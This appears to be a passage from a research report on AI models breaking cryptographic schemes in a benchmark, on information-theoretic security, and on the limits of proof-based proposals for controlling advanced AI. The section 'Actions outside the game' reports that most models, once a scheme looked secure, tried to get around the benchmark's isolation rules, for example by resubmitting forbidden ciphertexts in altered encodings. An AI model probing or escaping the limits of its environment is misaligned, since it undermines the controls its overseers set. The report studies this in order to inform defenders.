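The models did much better against versions with smaller keys or fewer rounds. Counting these weakened versions, Claude Mythos 5 broke 61 of the 142 schemes, and the other models each broke between 24 and 37. Some of the attacks on weakened versions exploited mistakes made in weakening the schemes, and most of the rest would not work at full strength. But a model's failure to break a scheme is weak evidence that the scheme is secure, because every attack had to finish within a time limit. For example, no model reproduced the known attack on SIKE, even though it takes only about an hour on a laptop.

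### Security without a hardness assumption

Information-theoretic security protects against more computation and better algorithms. For example, a one-time pad's ciphertext gives no information about the contents of the message, so a cleverer attacker can't learn more from it.

Message authentication can have the same kind of guarantee. Suppose the sender computes a GCM-style tag for a one-block message with an authentication key H and a mask that are truly random and used only once. A forgery of a different message succeeds only if H satisfies an equation with at most two solutions. Since H has 2^128 possible values, the forgery succeeds with probability at most 2^-127, whatever the attacker's intelligence or computing power.

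Such schemes use up fresh secret keys with every message. Someone must generate these keys with a physical source of randomness and deliver them safely. If the two sides generate the keys with a pseudorandom generator or send them with public-key encryption, security again depends on a hardness assumption. An attacker can also steal the keys, read the message on the screen or exploit a mistake. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read some Soviet messages because a supplier had printed pages of one-time pads twice.

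Standard digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key, can't have this kind of security because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one passed.

### Actions outside the game

In CryptanalysisBench, a separate program holds the secrets and answers only the requests that the game allows. When a full-strength scheme seemed secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for a way around those limits, for example by resubmitting the forbidden ciphertext in a slightly different encoding. GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of sessions for each such test. The attempts failed because Fluri and colleagues had isolated the program carefully, but few real systems have such a narrow interface.

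#### Proof as a limit on any intelligence

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because no intelligence can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People don't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, since checking one is much easier than finding it. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says a complete proof checker takes 350 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building hardware that won't run a program or carry out a dangerous action without a proof that it meets a specification written by people.

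The argument is right about mathematics but overstates the security guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware to check digital signatures, and every proof that forging a signature is infeasible assumes that some other problem is hard. A superhuman attacker who solved that problem would not have done anything provably impossible.

Specifications are another difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in satisfies the specification. Broader goals are even harder to specify. Commenters on *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the proposal, objected that nobody knows how to express a rule such as "don't help terrorists spread viruses" as a formula. Omohundro replied that simple rules would be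 enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that existing safety rules for people would be a starting point.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggests designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried or the attempt would have failed. Another, who had worked on provable security, wrote that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. The history in this report supports the second commenter. Researchers repeatedly revised their definitions of security for encrypted connections, which are far easier to describe than a physical lock and everything that someone might do to it.

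*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physics changes. So far, attackers have not needed new physics, because they could use ordinary effects that the model left out, such as differences in timing.

#### Attacks on the assumptions

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that people must expect exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system, even one with a proof. An attacker can break one of the proof's assumptions or exploit details that its model leaves out. For example, researchers examined two processor designs proven to protect sensitive programs from other software. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, such as that an interrupted program can resume only once, and turned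 every one into an attack. In another case, researchers proved that the operating system kernel seL4 keeps programs from reading each other's secrets. The Spectre attack later got around this guarantee by measuring small timing differences caused by instructions that a processor executes in advance.

Böhme recommends treating each successful attack as a counterexample. Developers would repair both the system and the method that failed to prevent the attack, then look for the next counterexample. Cryptographers revised their models of TLS and SSH in a similar way. Against a superhuman attacker, this approach works only if defenders find the counterexamples first, because the first real attack may do irreparable damage.

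Böhme also cites a theorem that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about every program. That is a weaker reason for pessimism, because developers only need to verify their own programs, which they can write in a way that makes a proof possible.

#### Confining the attacker to the gap

Many researchers in formal methods, who develop tools for proving properties of software, claim less than Tegmark and Omohundro. They argue that a proof that code meets its specification leaves an attacker only the differences between the specification and the real world to exploit, including side channels. They see the proof as one layer of defense among several.

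This layer can stop attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose a proof shows that a program for checking signatures only ever outputs 0 or 1. An attacker who could make the program run arbitrary code could make it output 2, which would contradict the proof. The proof therefore rules out every way of making the program run arbitrary code, even though the specification doesn't mention any. This holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as the processor behaves as the proof assumes. But the proof doesn't rule out attacks that read a secret without changing the output.

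#### Telling attackers where not to look

Koblitz and Menezes report a warning from Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, that security proofs also help adversaries. Adversaries can use a proof to rule out attacks that would waste their time. Consistent with this, the models in CryptanalysisBench turned to the interface once they thought the scheme was secure. But they reached that conclusion without a new proof, and a superhuman attacker would presumably need even less guidance. Defenders can also use a proof to focus their testing on what it doesn't cover.

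If Snow is right that attackers avoid what a theorem rules out, nearly all successful attacks on proved systems will exploit something outside the theorem, even if the proofs work very well. Böhme's examples of such attacks therefore show that assumptions can fail, but not how often they do or how many other attacks the proofs prevented.

### Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

For programming errors, AI should eventually favor defenders. An attacker needs only one mistake, but a proof permanently removes a whole class of them from a program. AI systems are getting much better at writing such proofs, as the work on Signal's code and the 123 open-source libraries shows. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI models had to write both the code and its proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in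 Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Defenders benefit only after they have verified the important code and installed it everywhere. Until then, attackers can use AI to search unverified programs for vulnerabilities. This period could be especially dangerous for devices that rarely receive updates.

Defenders have no comparable way to rule out every attack on a hardness assumption. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show how hard it is to break AES with a 128-bit key. Defenders can only try to find attacks before their adversaries do, then replace any algorithm that fails. This worked for HAWK because nobody was using it yet. Replacing a widely used algorithm takes years and can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded.

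Checking the results can also slow defenders down. Claude developed the attack on reduced AES in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a practical attack is easy to verify because anyone can run it. Attacks that are too slow to run therefore take the longest to verify, although they pose the least immediate danger. A machine-checked proof can help with these, but experts still have to check that the theorem is worded correctly.

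Designers can prepare for an unexpected algorithm by following CIRG's recommendations to choose the highest security level that an application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. If a new attack halves the exponent, a scheme designed for 256-bit security still takes 2^128 steps to break, while one designed for 128 bits takes only 2^64. But longer keys don't help much against an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so they can't replace a second scheme based on different mathematics.

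For actions outside the game, neither side has a clear advantage. AI systems can help defenders look for attacker abilities that a security model leaves out, but no checker can confirm that they have found them all. Defenders can instead restrict what the real system allows. For example, a signing device can accept only messages in one fixed format, always take the same time to answer, and stop after a set number of requests. Even a superhuman attacker can do much less to such a device than to a general-purpose server.
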